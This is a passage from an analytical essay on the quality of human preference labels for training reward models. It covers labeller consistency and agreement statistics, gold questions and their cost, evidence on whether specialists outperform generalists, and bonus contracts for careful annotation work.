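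A gap of 15 points between two scores does not prove an error. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the person had scored two different responses, which may well have deserved different scores. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, response and model.

The PluriHarms scores come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to score higher, yet they still classed a gap of 16 to 30 points in that direction as "marginally inconsistent", and 65% of the answers on those four pairs fell into that class. The other three pairs are a fairer test because their prompts mean the same thing. On those pairs, 29% of the answers differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

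Some contradictions are difficult to explain away. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 and 0 for harm to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues read through the 44 strict repeats and sorted them by likely cause:

- In 25 they thought the person had no real preference, as with the greeting.
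- In 14 they thought the person had formed a view on the spot. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next.
- Four looked like careless reading.
- One looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers sorted these cases by their own judgement, and the surrounding conversation may explain some of them. For example, a polite reply to a thank-you scored 100 once and 50 another time, but the advice before it may have differed.

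A person's scores can also change while their preference stays the same. Suppose someone rates response A at 60 and response B at 40 on Monday, then A at 90 and B at 70 on Thursday. Both scores rose by 30 points, but the person still prefers A. The inconsistency rates for scores therefore can't be used as error rates for preference labels.

Inconsistency also seems to be linked to error. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, some of the link may come from people who stay near the top of the scale, since a person who gives every prompt 95 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would give a better reward model.

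They also suggest showing the same two responses again in the opposite order, a check that suits comparisons well. A labeller who always clicks on the left would then contradict every earlier choice. Checks of this sort will not reveal that two labellers attach different meanings to "helpful". If one always rewards information and the other always rewards emotional support, both would pass.

### Agreement between labellers

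Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two labellers choose the same response. Two people who pick at random already agree half the time, which makes 73% less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by putting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o, and the expected agreement, p_e, is what two labellers would reach if they kept their usual rates of choosing each option but ignored the responses. If each labeller chooses A and B equally often, p_e is 0.5, and 73% agreement gives κ = (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

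Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one option is rare. Two labellers who each mark a random 5% of responses as harmful agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), yet their expected kappa is zero. In a comparison, software can place the responses on the left and right at random, which keeps the split close to even. Kappa is then about 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement rate, so it gives the same information as p_o on another scale. Kappa corrects only for agreement by chance, so two labellers who both always choose the longer response have a kappa of 1.

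Buyers naturally want to turn agreement into accuracy. This is possible if every comparison has a right answer, both labellers have the same accuracy a, and they make their mistakes independently. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p_o = a² + (1 − a)², so a = (1 + √(2p_o − 1)) / 2

For p_o = 0.73 the result is (1 + √0.46)/2, or about 84%, the figure used for the mistakes workforce described earlier. The equation has a second solution at 16%, since two people who nearly always choose the worse response also agree 73% of the time. Two labellers of unequal skill can also reach 73% agreement, for example if one is right 95% of the time and the other 76%, so the pair's average is a poor guide to either labeller's accuracy.

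Shared misunderstandings do more damage. Suppose a badly worded instruction leads every labeller to prefer the wrong response in a fifth of comparisons. They still agree 73% of the time there, because they follow the misreading as reliably as they follow the rest of the instructions. But they are right only 16% of the time in that fifth, and their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 16%, or about 70%. Agreement hasn't moved at all. (Statistical methods that estimate reliability from overlapping labels, without any gold questions, usually rely on the same assumption of independence.)

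Many labellers answer on a scale with more than two points, and plain kappa treats "A much better" against "A slightly better" as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement according to its distance on the scale:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights penalise labels two steps apart twice as much as labels one step apart, and quadratic weights penalise them four times as much.

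| Steps between their two labels | Observed share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% |

For these labels, unweighted kappa is 0.25, linearly weighted kappa is 0.47 and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.64. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three, so a buyer needs to know which weighting each vendor used before comparing their figures.

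Weighted kappa can also mislead a developer who reduces the scale to a binary choice before training. It penalizes a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" as much as one between "A much better" and "about the same", because both are two steps apart on the scale. Only the first reverses which response the reward model learns to prefer. For binary training, it is more useful to measure how often labels agree on which response is better.

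### Agreement with the developer

When labellers stand in for the developer's judgement, the developer can check their labels by having its own staff judge some of the same comparisons. Disagreement among the staff limits how often a labeller can agree with them. In an OpenAI summarisation project before InstructGPT, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each researcher's quick judgement matches the team's considered view 84% of the time, a contractor who always matches the considered view will agree with any one researcher only 84% of the time. To reach the 75% agreement that OpenAI looked for in its screening test, a contractor would need to match the considered view about 87% of the time. A developer can raise the limit by having several researchers discuss each test comparison and settle on an answer.

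This check works better for questions of policy than for questions of fact. If the researchers believe something false about ibuprofen, a contractor who shares their mistake will score higher than a nurse who knows better.

### Gold questions and the price of precision

Gold questions allow routine monitoring by keeping a running score of how often each labeller matches an answer key. Errors are therefore measured against the judgment of whoever wrote the key, which might be the developer's staff, a panel of doctors or a group of trusted labellers.

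A score on a small set of questions is only an estimate. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a labeller answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. That may be precise enough for overall accuracy. To measure the same person's accuracy in medicine, code and law separately, a buyer has to divide the questions between them, and with 20 in a category the margin grows to about 18 points. The following figures use the illustrative specialist price of $30 a label.

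| Gold questions in one category | Margin at a score of 80% | Chance that a labeller with 70% accuracy scores at least 80% | Cost for one labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | 24% | $600 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 8% | $1,500 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 2% | $3,000 |
| 250 | ±5 points | under 0.1% | $7,500 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Twenty gold questions in each of ten categories would cost $6,000 per labeller. If gold questions make up 10% of the work, the labeller must make 2,000 judgements to answer all 200. At eleven minutes each, that is about 370 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, before the buyer has a rough estimate of that person's skill in each category. Gold scores have the same margins of error when buyers use them to set a labeller's pay.

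The choice of questions also affects the score. Buyers prefer gold questions with undisputed answers, and Scale AI built its set in 2019 from comparisons on which several trusted labellers agreed. Such a set leaves out most of the close calls, so labellers will usually score higher on it than on ordinary work. Suppose three trusted labellers from the close-calls workforce described earlier had to agree on each question. They would agree by chance on a quarter of the equally good pairs, and those chance agreements would make up about 23% of the set. Their colleagues would score about 89% on average, compared with 73% if the buyer checked ordinary work against one other person's choices. If the trusted labellers share a misunderstanding, the answer key will contain it too, and anyone who avoids it will lose marks.

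Errors in the answer key also lower the scores of good labellers. If a random 5% of its answers are wrong, a perfect labeller scores 95%, and one with a true accuracy of 84% scores about 81%. Labellers may also learn to recognise gold questions and take more care over them than over the rest.

### Two models of unequal quality

Gold questions don't work for people who judge answers to their own prompts, such as ChatGPT users who see two responses side by side. The company can't choose the prompts or fix the right answers in advance. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses with different models, one known to be better than the other. Someone who reads carefully should choose the better model's response more often than someone who clicks at random.

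Let μ be the probability that an attentive person prefers the better model's response, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The user then chooses the better model with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.74 and a user chooses the better model in 62% of cases, the estimate of η is 0.12/0.24, or 0.5.

A developer can't separate η from μ using the choices alone. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a barely attentive one (η = 0.2) with μ = 1 both choose the better model 60% of the time. The developer therefore has to estimate μ separately, and Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of comparisons. With only 30 judgements and a true μ of 0.74, the estimate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

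There is also little evidence about each user. If the 62% came from 50 choices, it would have a margin of error of about 13 points, a range that includes everything from random clicking to full attention. An algorithm that pools many users can estimate each user's η somewhat better, because it also learns how common careless users are. If the better model had won 98% of careful comparisons instead of 74%, the same 62% would put η at roughly 0.25 and rule out anything above about 0.5. But a model may learn little from comparisons between a good response and a hopeless one, and Cai and Li cite earlier work which found that very large gaps can hinder training.

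A test of the method used 400 simulated users who judged 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and random picks stood in for careless ones. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive improved the language models trained on the labels. In one set of runs, this filtering raised the share of test prompts on which the trained model beat its starting point from 58% to 64% when μ was 0.98, and from 60% to 64% when μ was 0.74. When both responses came from the same model (μ = 0.5), the share stayed at 59%. The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so these results are weak evidence of how well it describes real users.

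The basic model gives every user the same μ, although real users differ. A careful user may look careless because they ask only easy questions, get two good answers every time, and choose between them almost evenly. Another may look careless because they prefer the weaker model's shorter replies, even though they read closely. A confident user who always believes the better model's polished mistakes would look attentive.

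### Labels flagged by a trained model

The cheapest check needs no extra human judgements. Cleanlab, an open-source tool, compares each recorded label with a trained model's prediction and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five public datasets and called the flagged share an estimated noise ratio.

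| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The table shows that the tool flagged two in five labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, because a flag means only that a label and a model disagree, and either may be at fault. If every label in a dataset were right and the model predicted only 70% of them correctly, the tool could flag up to 30%. If the model had learned the labellers' bias towards long answers, the tool would miss the labels that this bias had made wrong, and might flag correct labels that favoured a short answer. Pan and colleagues report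 no human check of the flagged labels.

Their method may also suit some of these datasets better than others, because it predicts a score for each response to a prompt separately. This fits HelpSteer, which contains ratings of single responses. In comparison data such as HH-RLHF, "chosen" means only that a response beat its rival. If the team fed HH-RLHF to Cleanlab one response at a time, a mediocre answer that was correctly chosen over a terrible one could look like an error.

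Labels may also conflict because Anthropic's instructions let crowdworkers define "helpful" for themselves, so workers could contradict one another even though each chose as intended. A model trained on everyone's labels learns a blend of their definitions and may flag people whose definition is unusual.

Anyone with the data can test the most alarming reading, which is that 39% of the HH-RLHF labels were flipped at random. If that were true, even a perfect reward model would match only about 61% of held-out labels, so a model that clearly beats 61% would rule out random errors on that scale.

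## How much does labellers' skill vary with the subject?

A skill table lists each labeller's accuracy in each category, so a buyer could see whom to trust with coding comparisons and whom with medical ones. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Code | Medicine | Physics | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 90% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Nurse | 65% | 86% | 60% | 61% |
| Generalist | 66% | 64% | 60% | 59% |

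The generalist's 66% in code reflects a lack of skill, since the programmer scores 90% on the same comparisons. None of the three labellers does well in physics, perhaps because the comparisons are hard. A physicist might do much better, and so might these three with a textbook and more time. The scores for short stories are just as low, but more skill may not raise them. If 60% of careful readers prefer plain prose and the answer key follows the majority, careful readers will score 60% on average.

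Labellers may disagree because some lack skill, as in physics, or because their tastes differ, as in fiction. Hiring novelists won't raise agreement scores for short stories if novelists disagree with each other as much as other people do. Having labellers judge the same answers twice helps to distinguish the two causes, because people with settled tastes tend to repeat their choices. It also helps to check labels against an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the worked solution to a physics problem.

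### HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA recruited labellers by subject for a public set of 40,476 comparisons, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

| Subset | Extra requirement for labellers | Vendor | Comparisons | Share | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | Scale AI | 18,638 | 46.0% | 0.896 |
| STEM | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | 4,918 | 12.2% | 0.894 |
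| Code | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI | 8,857 | 21.9% | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | Translated | 8,063 | 19.9% | 0.857 |

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each comparison and gave a short reason. They used a six-point scale with no tie, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second response is much better). They could use a search engine but not a language model.

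NVIDIA filtered out some of the disagreement between labellers before calculating the quadratic-weighted kappas, which look excellent and almost identical. For each comparison, it kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. It also dropped any comparison for which a labeller had found neither response valid.

That filter would make even random clicking look reliable. Suppose three people each pick one of the six options at random, and the filter compares their highest and lowest labels. Of the 216 possible sets of three labels, 60 survive: 27 in which everyone favours the first response, 27 in which everyone favours the second, and 6 that mix "slightly better" in both directions. Among the survivors, the average squared gap between two labels is 1.47, against 8.6 expected by chance, so

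κ_w = 1 − 1.47/8.6 = 0.83

With five labellers, the filter for disagreement would never remove anything, because at least three of the five must favour the same response and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. A kappa of 0.89 after this treatment is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and the share of comparisons that the filter removed would be more informative. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figures partly to filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

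The filter also removes comparisons that good judges disagree on. NVIDIA reasoned that a large disagreement meant the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. A buyer would need the discarded labels to find out which of these happened, and in which subjects.

Even the lower kappa for the multilingual subset may be weak evidence about skill. Translated's labellers chose labels nearer the middle of the scale, so two of their labels would be closer together by chance, which lowers kappa for the same amount of actual disagreement. The published spread of scores implies that the average squared gap between two labels on the same comparison was about 0.9 in both the multilingual and the general subset.

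### Reward models trained on the subsets

Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on different subsets and tested them on two benchmarks. Both consist mostly of pairs in which one response is correct and the other contains an error. RM-Bench also varies the length and formatting of the responses, to check whether a reward model scores a wrong answer higher when it looks better.

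| Labels used for training | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, overall | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and code | 79.9% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 66.7% |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% |
| All four subsets | 78.5% | 66.1% | 68.9% | 71.4% |
| General only | 77.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| STEM only | 78.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

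The best models beat earlier published reward models by about ten points on each benchmark. Part of that gain comes from the newer base model, which already scored 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on NVIDIA's older HelpSteer2 labels.

Software engineers' labels did not produce a reward model that was especially good at code. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the engineers' model scored below the one trained on generalists' labels, but only by two questions (the scores move in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies a set of 42). On RM-Bench's code questions, the engineers' model scored 2.4 points above the generalists' model but below the STEM model.

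The code-only model's low scores could reflect NVIDIA's instructions more than the engineers' skill. NVIDIA told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while both benchmarks count only correctness. The model scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the correct response also has the fuller presentation, and 52.2% on the hard pairs, where the incorrect response has the fuller presentation.

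The multilingual model's success on RM-Bench also seems to have little to do with expertise. When the wrong response was longer, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the share for the model trained on the other three subsets fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Yet when the researchers used each reward model to train Llama further, the multilingual model raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 69.8, while the other model raised it to 87.0.

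These results don't isolate the effect of expertise, because no generalists judged the same comparisons as the specialists. NVIDIA told its general labellers to skip any prompt that required coding. The subsets differ in their prompts, instructions and size, as well as in who labelled them. Some of the generalists may also have had science degrees, since the rules didn't exclude people who did.

Labels also differed by vendor. Scale AI's labellers mostly called one response clearly better, while Translated's did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained people to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, from an older collection called ShareGPT, were easier. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their labels followed Scale's pattern, which somewhat supports the vendor explanation.

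The dataset also does not cover the professions whose members charge some of the highest rates, because NVIDIA told labellers to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

### Specialists and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, comes closer to the experiment a buyer needs. Two screened specialists and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. MultiPref's creators assumed that labellers within a group would not vary. Jha (2026) tested that assumption in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two specialists gave different labels 50.1% of the time, with a tie as one of the options.

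The crowdworkers' rate can't have been much better. On 2,885 comparisons, or 27.6%, the members of each pair agreed with each other. If agreement in one pair were independent of agreement in the other, two crowdworkers would have agreed 0.276/0.499 of the time, or 55%. The crowdworkers probably agreed less often than that, because both pairs were likely to agree on easy comparisons. These figures don't show which group was more consistent.

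On those 2,885 comparisons, the specialists' shared label differed from the crowdworkers' 23.6% of the time. The two pairs chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons, and only one pair called a tie in 14.4%. Jha calls 9.2% a lower bound, because comparisons on which both members of each pair agree tend to be easier.

The 9.2% does not necessarily reflect a difference in expertise, because two pairs of equally skilled people would also contradict each other. Suppose all four labellers are right 82% of the time, make their mistakes independently and never choose a tie. Each pair is then unanimously right on 67% of comparisons and unanimously wrong on 3%. When both pairs are unanimous, they pick opposite winners about 9% of the time, as they did in MultiPref.

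A second dataset supports this reading. MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, has labels from its own authors and from experts they recruited. Jha found that the two groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous. These two groups of skilled judges contradicted each other nearly as often as specialists and crowdworkers did. A fairer test of expertise would check whether a specialist and a crowdworker agree less often than two specialists or two crowdworkers do.

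Neither dataset has an independent answer key, so when crowdworkers and specialists disagree, the labels alone can't show which group judges better. Three AI labellers agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the specialists, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to noise in the AI labellers' judgements, then withdrew the explanation because the more consistent AI labellers favoured the crowdworkers less. The analysis also pools all subjects, so it can't show how labellers' skill varies by subject.

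Some of the disagreement seems to reflect close calls. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref and treated agreement among the four labellers as a sign of a strong preference. Their models scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, than models trained with ordinary Bradley-Terry. Random strength rankings brought no such gain on that benchmark. If people had disagreed purely through carelessness, their level of agreement should have been no more useful than random rankings.

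### Writing and empathy

Creative writing provides much clearer evidence that training changes how people judge. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with training from a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programme and 516 college-educated general readers chose between excerpts by human writers and by AI models. When the models worked only from a prompt, the MFA readers favoured the human writing for quality by almost eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI's.

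The MFA readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, which is barely above chance. Higher agreement suggests a shared standard, but a company that sells a story app to the general public may care more about what the 516 general readers prefer.

The difference between the groups also depends on which model wrote the text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports how often a majority of each group preferred the human writing for quality, before and after developers fine-tuned the AI on a particular author's work.

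| | AI working from a prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists prefer the human text | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| General readers prefer the human text | 44.0% | 31.1% |

The gap shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7, possibly because fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that specialists had used to recognise AI text. A table of labellers' skill would therefore go out of date as models change. A buyer who measured the value of MFA readers on last year's model might pay for a difference that had largely disappeared.

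Specialists and crowdworkers also differ when they judge empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines a set of conversations in which the median expert judged the response dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker read the response as validating or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because their own judgements determined which conversations to count. Still, a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels could learn to reward replies that experts find dismissive.

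### When specialists disagree with each other

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric and instructions to rate 360 AI responses about mental health on eight qualities. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30. This is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from the raters or chance. A common minimum for acceptable agreement is 0.40.

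Some of the three psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. This wasn't due to carelessness, since in interviews each described a coherent clinical philosophy that explained the scores. If a buyer used one psychiatrist's answers as the key, a skill table would show the other two as weak labellers. Averaging the scores might produce a standard that none of the three would accept.

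Specialists agree more when the question is narrower. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged particular features of emotional support and reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on whether a response soothes and 0.69 on whether it helps the person reframe the problem. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts checked professional-reasoning answers against a list of criteria and had a kappa of 0.59. The better AI graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

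*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that biomedical researchers who answered questions about published papers agreed fully or partly on 406 of 488 question instances (83.2%). It explains that some of the remaining differences were not errors, because the experts had made compatible points about different parts of a paper. A buyer who required identical answers would have marked some good answers as wrong.

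Specialists do sometimes agree on broad judgements, though. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), pairs of experts judging the overall usefulness of AI-written literature reviews reached an agreement of 0.861. But when experts compared AI-written research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. That study used ten pairs of reports, and the reports in each pair may have been closer in quality than the literature reviews were.

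Two specialists can also disagree on many individual cases while applying mostly the same standard. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers to rate the same 2,000 research ideas and trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings.

| Ratings to predict | Model trained on researcher 1 | Model trained on researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1's | 76.6% | 74.7% |
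| Researcher 2's | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Each figure is the share of idea pairs the model put in the right order. This share was 2 to 5 points higher when a model was trained on the labels of the researcher it was tested on, rather than the other's. Most of what the models learned about one researcher's taste therefore carried over to the other, and a buyer could pool their labels and lose only a little accuracy. Two researchers are too few to show whether this holds for research ideas in general, let alone for psychiatry.

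### Do credentials predict skill?

Pota writes in *Expertise as Proxy* that model developers and labour platforms usually define an expert as someone with a relevant master's degree or doctorate. Pota interviewed expert labellers from platforms including Surge AI and Outlier, and found that the platforms used opaque criteria to grant the title of expert and withdrew it arbitrarily.

Pota also argues that degrees suit some subjects better than others. In science and engineering, a question often has one correct answer, and reviewers can converge on it. In the humanities, expertise lies partly in debate, and RLHF reduces that expertise to remembering facts. These conclusions come from interviews that didn't measure anyone's accuracy, but they fit the difference between physics and short stories in the invented skill table.

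Asking specialists how they judge may not help much either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals. The researchers adapted a language model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background and then adding their written scoring criteria. The criteria made the imitation worse for seven experts, better for one and no different for one. The experts had written their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and the adaptation method may also have handled long descriptions badly. Even so, testing candidates on real comparisons seems safer than relying on an interview about their methods.

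The evidence from all these studies is uneven across categories.

| Category | What is known about a specialist advantage |
|---|---|
| Creative writing | Specialists agree with one another far more than general readers do and often choose differently, but the difference nearly vanishes for a fine-tuned model |
| Empathic communication | Specialists are more consistent about which responses are dismissive |
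| Mental-health answers | No clear advantage: therapists' ratings follow the public's, and psychiatrists disagree with each other |
| Mixed subjects, in MultiPref | No difference beyond what two equally skilled groups could produce |
| STEM, code and languages other than English | Not measured in HelpSteer3-Preference, because no generalists judged the specialists' comparisons |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Not measured in HelpSteer3-Preference, which excludes it, or separately in Jha's analysis of MultiPref |

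The evidence that therapists' ratings follow the public's is weak. It comes from *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), which had only 23 therapist responses. Both groups tended to rate AI answers above those of human therapists.

Even in the two categories with positive evidence, the studies show that labellers are consistent, not that they are accurate. None of the studies tests specialists against generalists on comparisons with a checkable answer, which would be the most direct way to find out whether a credential is worth its price.

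A buyer could run this test fairly cheaply by starting with a skill table with only two rows, one for specialists and one for generalists. Fifty people from each group could judge five gold questions each in the same category. If the specialists scored 85% and the generalists 75%, the ten-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points. At the illustrative prices of $30 and $5 a label, the test would cost $8,750, not much more than the $7,500 needed to measure one specialist's accuracy to within 5 points. The buyer would learn whether specialists are better on average in that category, but five answers per person would be far too few to identify the best specialists.

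## How can a buyer pay for careful work?

A buyer can hire a labeller with the right skills and still get careless labels. A nurse who would judge 85% of medical comparisons correctly if she read them closely may skim both responses and click on one. The buyer gets a label in the same format at the same price either way. Economists call this problem moral hazard and study it with a principal-agent model, in which the principal (here the buyer) sets the terms of pay and the agent (the labeller) then decides how hard to work. The buyer can't see the labeller's effort, so pay has to depend on something that effort affects, such as the labeller's score on a sample of checked answers.

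### How large the bonus must be

Suppose that judging a comparison carefully costs a labeller $2 in time and concentration. Care raises their accuracy from 50%, the rate for random clicking, to 85%. Under a flat fee, the labeller loses $2 by taking care and gains nothing. The buyer therefore checks a random 10% of comparisons and pays a bonus for each correct checked answer, without revealing which comparisons these are. Care pays if

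check rate × gain in accuracy × bonus ≥ cost of care

Here that means 0.10 × 0.35 × bonus ≥ $2, so the bonus must be at least $57.

This bonus is much larger than the illustrative $5 for a generalist's label, but the labeller wins it on only 8.5% of comparisons, so it costs the buyer an average of $4.86 per comparison. More checking doesn't lower this average. If the buyer checked every comparison, the minimum bonus would fall to $5.71, but the labeller would win it 85% of the time, so the average would still be $4.86.

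More checking reduces the role of luck. With 10 checks in 100 comparisons, a careful labeller's bonuses average $486 with a standard deviation of about $65. With 100 checks, the standard deviation is about $20.

A labeller who clicks at random also gets half the checked answers right and collects $2.86 per comparison for no effort. The buyer can recover this money by lowering the flat fee, but only until the fee reaches zero. To recover more, the buyer would have to charge labellers deposits or fines.

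### Fixed bonuses and pay per correct answer

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses such contracts for preference labels. As in Cai and Li's method, η is a labeller's attentiveness, which here means the chance that they judge a comparison carefully instead of picking at random. A comparison has no right answer, so if 70% of people would prefer response A, a careful labeller chooses A with a probability of 70%.

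Close comparisons are therefore a poor test of effort. Suppose that on every comparison a careful labeller and an expert each have an 80% chance of choosing the more popular response. They agree 68% of the time. A labeller who is careful on only four comparisons in five, and guesses at random on the rest, agrees with the expert 64.4% of the time, so the buyer has to detect a difference of 3.6 percentage points. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 of a labeller's comparisons to distinguish careful from careless work with reasonable confidence. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week and the buyer wants a weekly assessment, experts would have to check 10% to 50% of the labels, and the buyer might as well have them do the labelling.

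Their alternative is to show labellers some comparisons twice. If a fully careful person repeats 99% of their choices, someone who is careful four times in five repeats about 89%, a much easier difference to detect. But in the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all being careful, checking repeats would be no more informative than the expert in the example above. Paying for consistency also rewards labellers who always choose the longer response, since they pass every check with almost no work. The model leaves out this strategy.

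The buyer has to turn the results of any check into pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. A binary contract pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing a test, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure each against an ideal in which the buyer can see η directly. The buyer falls short of this ideal because labellers dislike risk and need higher average pay to accept a contract that depends partly on luck.

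When the number of checks per labeller, n, is large, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best binary contract and 1/n under the best linear one. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 cuts the shortfall to about a hundredth under a linear contract, but only to about a fourteenth under a binary one. No contract of any form can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n.

An example helps explain why fixed bonuses do worse. A labeller with the costs and accuracy given earlier judges 200 comparisons, of which the buyer checks 20, and earns $600 for getting at least 14 of those right. Taking care over all 200 costs $400 and gives a 98% chance of passing. Taking care over only 170 costs $340 and gives a 91% chance. This saves $60 and lowers the expected bonus by about $42, so the labeller gains by slacking off a little. With more checks, the result depends less on luck,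 but the labeller can then work closer to the pass mark, so some risk of missing the bonus remains. A bonus of just over $57 per correct checked answer would give the same labeller a reason to take care over all 200.

These rates apply as the number of checks grows large, so they don't show which contract is better with 20 checks. They also depend on labellers disliking risk. In the model, if a labeller cared only about average pay, the company would get its ideal result with a single check, as long as there was no limit on how high or low the payment could go. The company also has to know what effort costs the labeller. A real buyer would have to guess that $2 cost, and if the guess was too low, the bonus might not lead the labeller to take any care.

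### An experiment with gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the binary-contract result to a broad class of statistical tests. They conclude from the theory that gold questions should have certain answers and look like ordinary work. To find suitable comparisons, they select the ones on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts review the selection. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about.

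They tested the second rule with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Each participant judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Participants earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both gold questions right. They knew that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions. Half of them saw ordinary-looking gold questions, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

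| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless people slightly better, but the two gaps differ by only 4 points. With seven answers from each of 90 people, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 10 points, even if half of each group passed. The added instruction was also flawed because it named a response at random, so following it sometimes meant selecting the less safe one. Someone who read both responses closely and followed the main instructions but overlooked the extra sentence would have failed.

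Everyone in the experiment could earn the same bonus, so the results can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Testing that would require a third group paid a flat fee. The results support using gold questions to identify good labellers, but the experiment didn't test whether a bonus can improve the others.

### When an AI tool does the work

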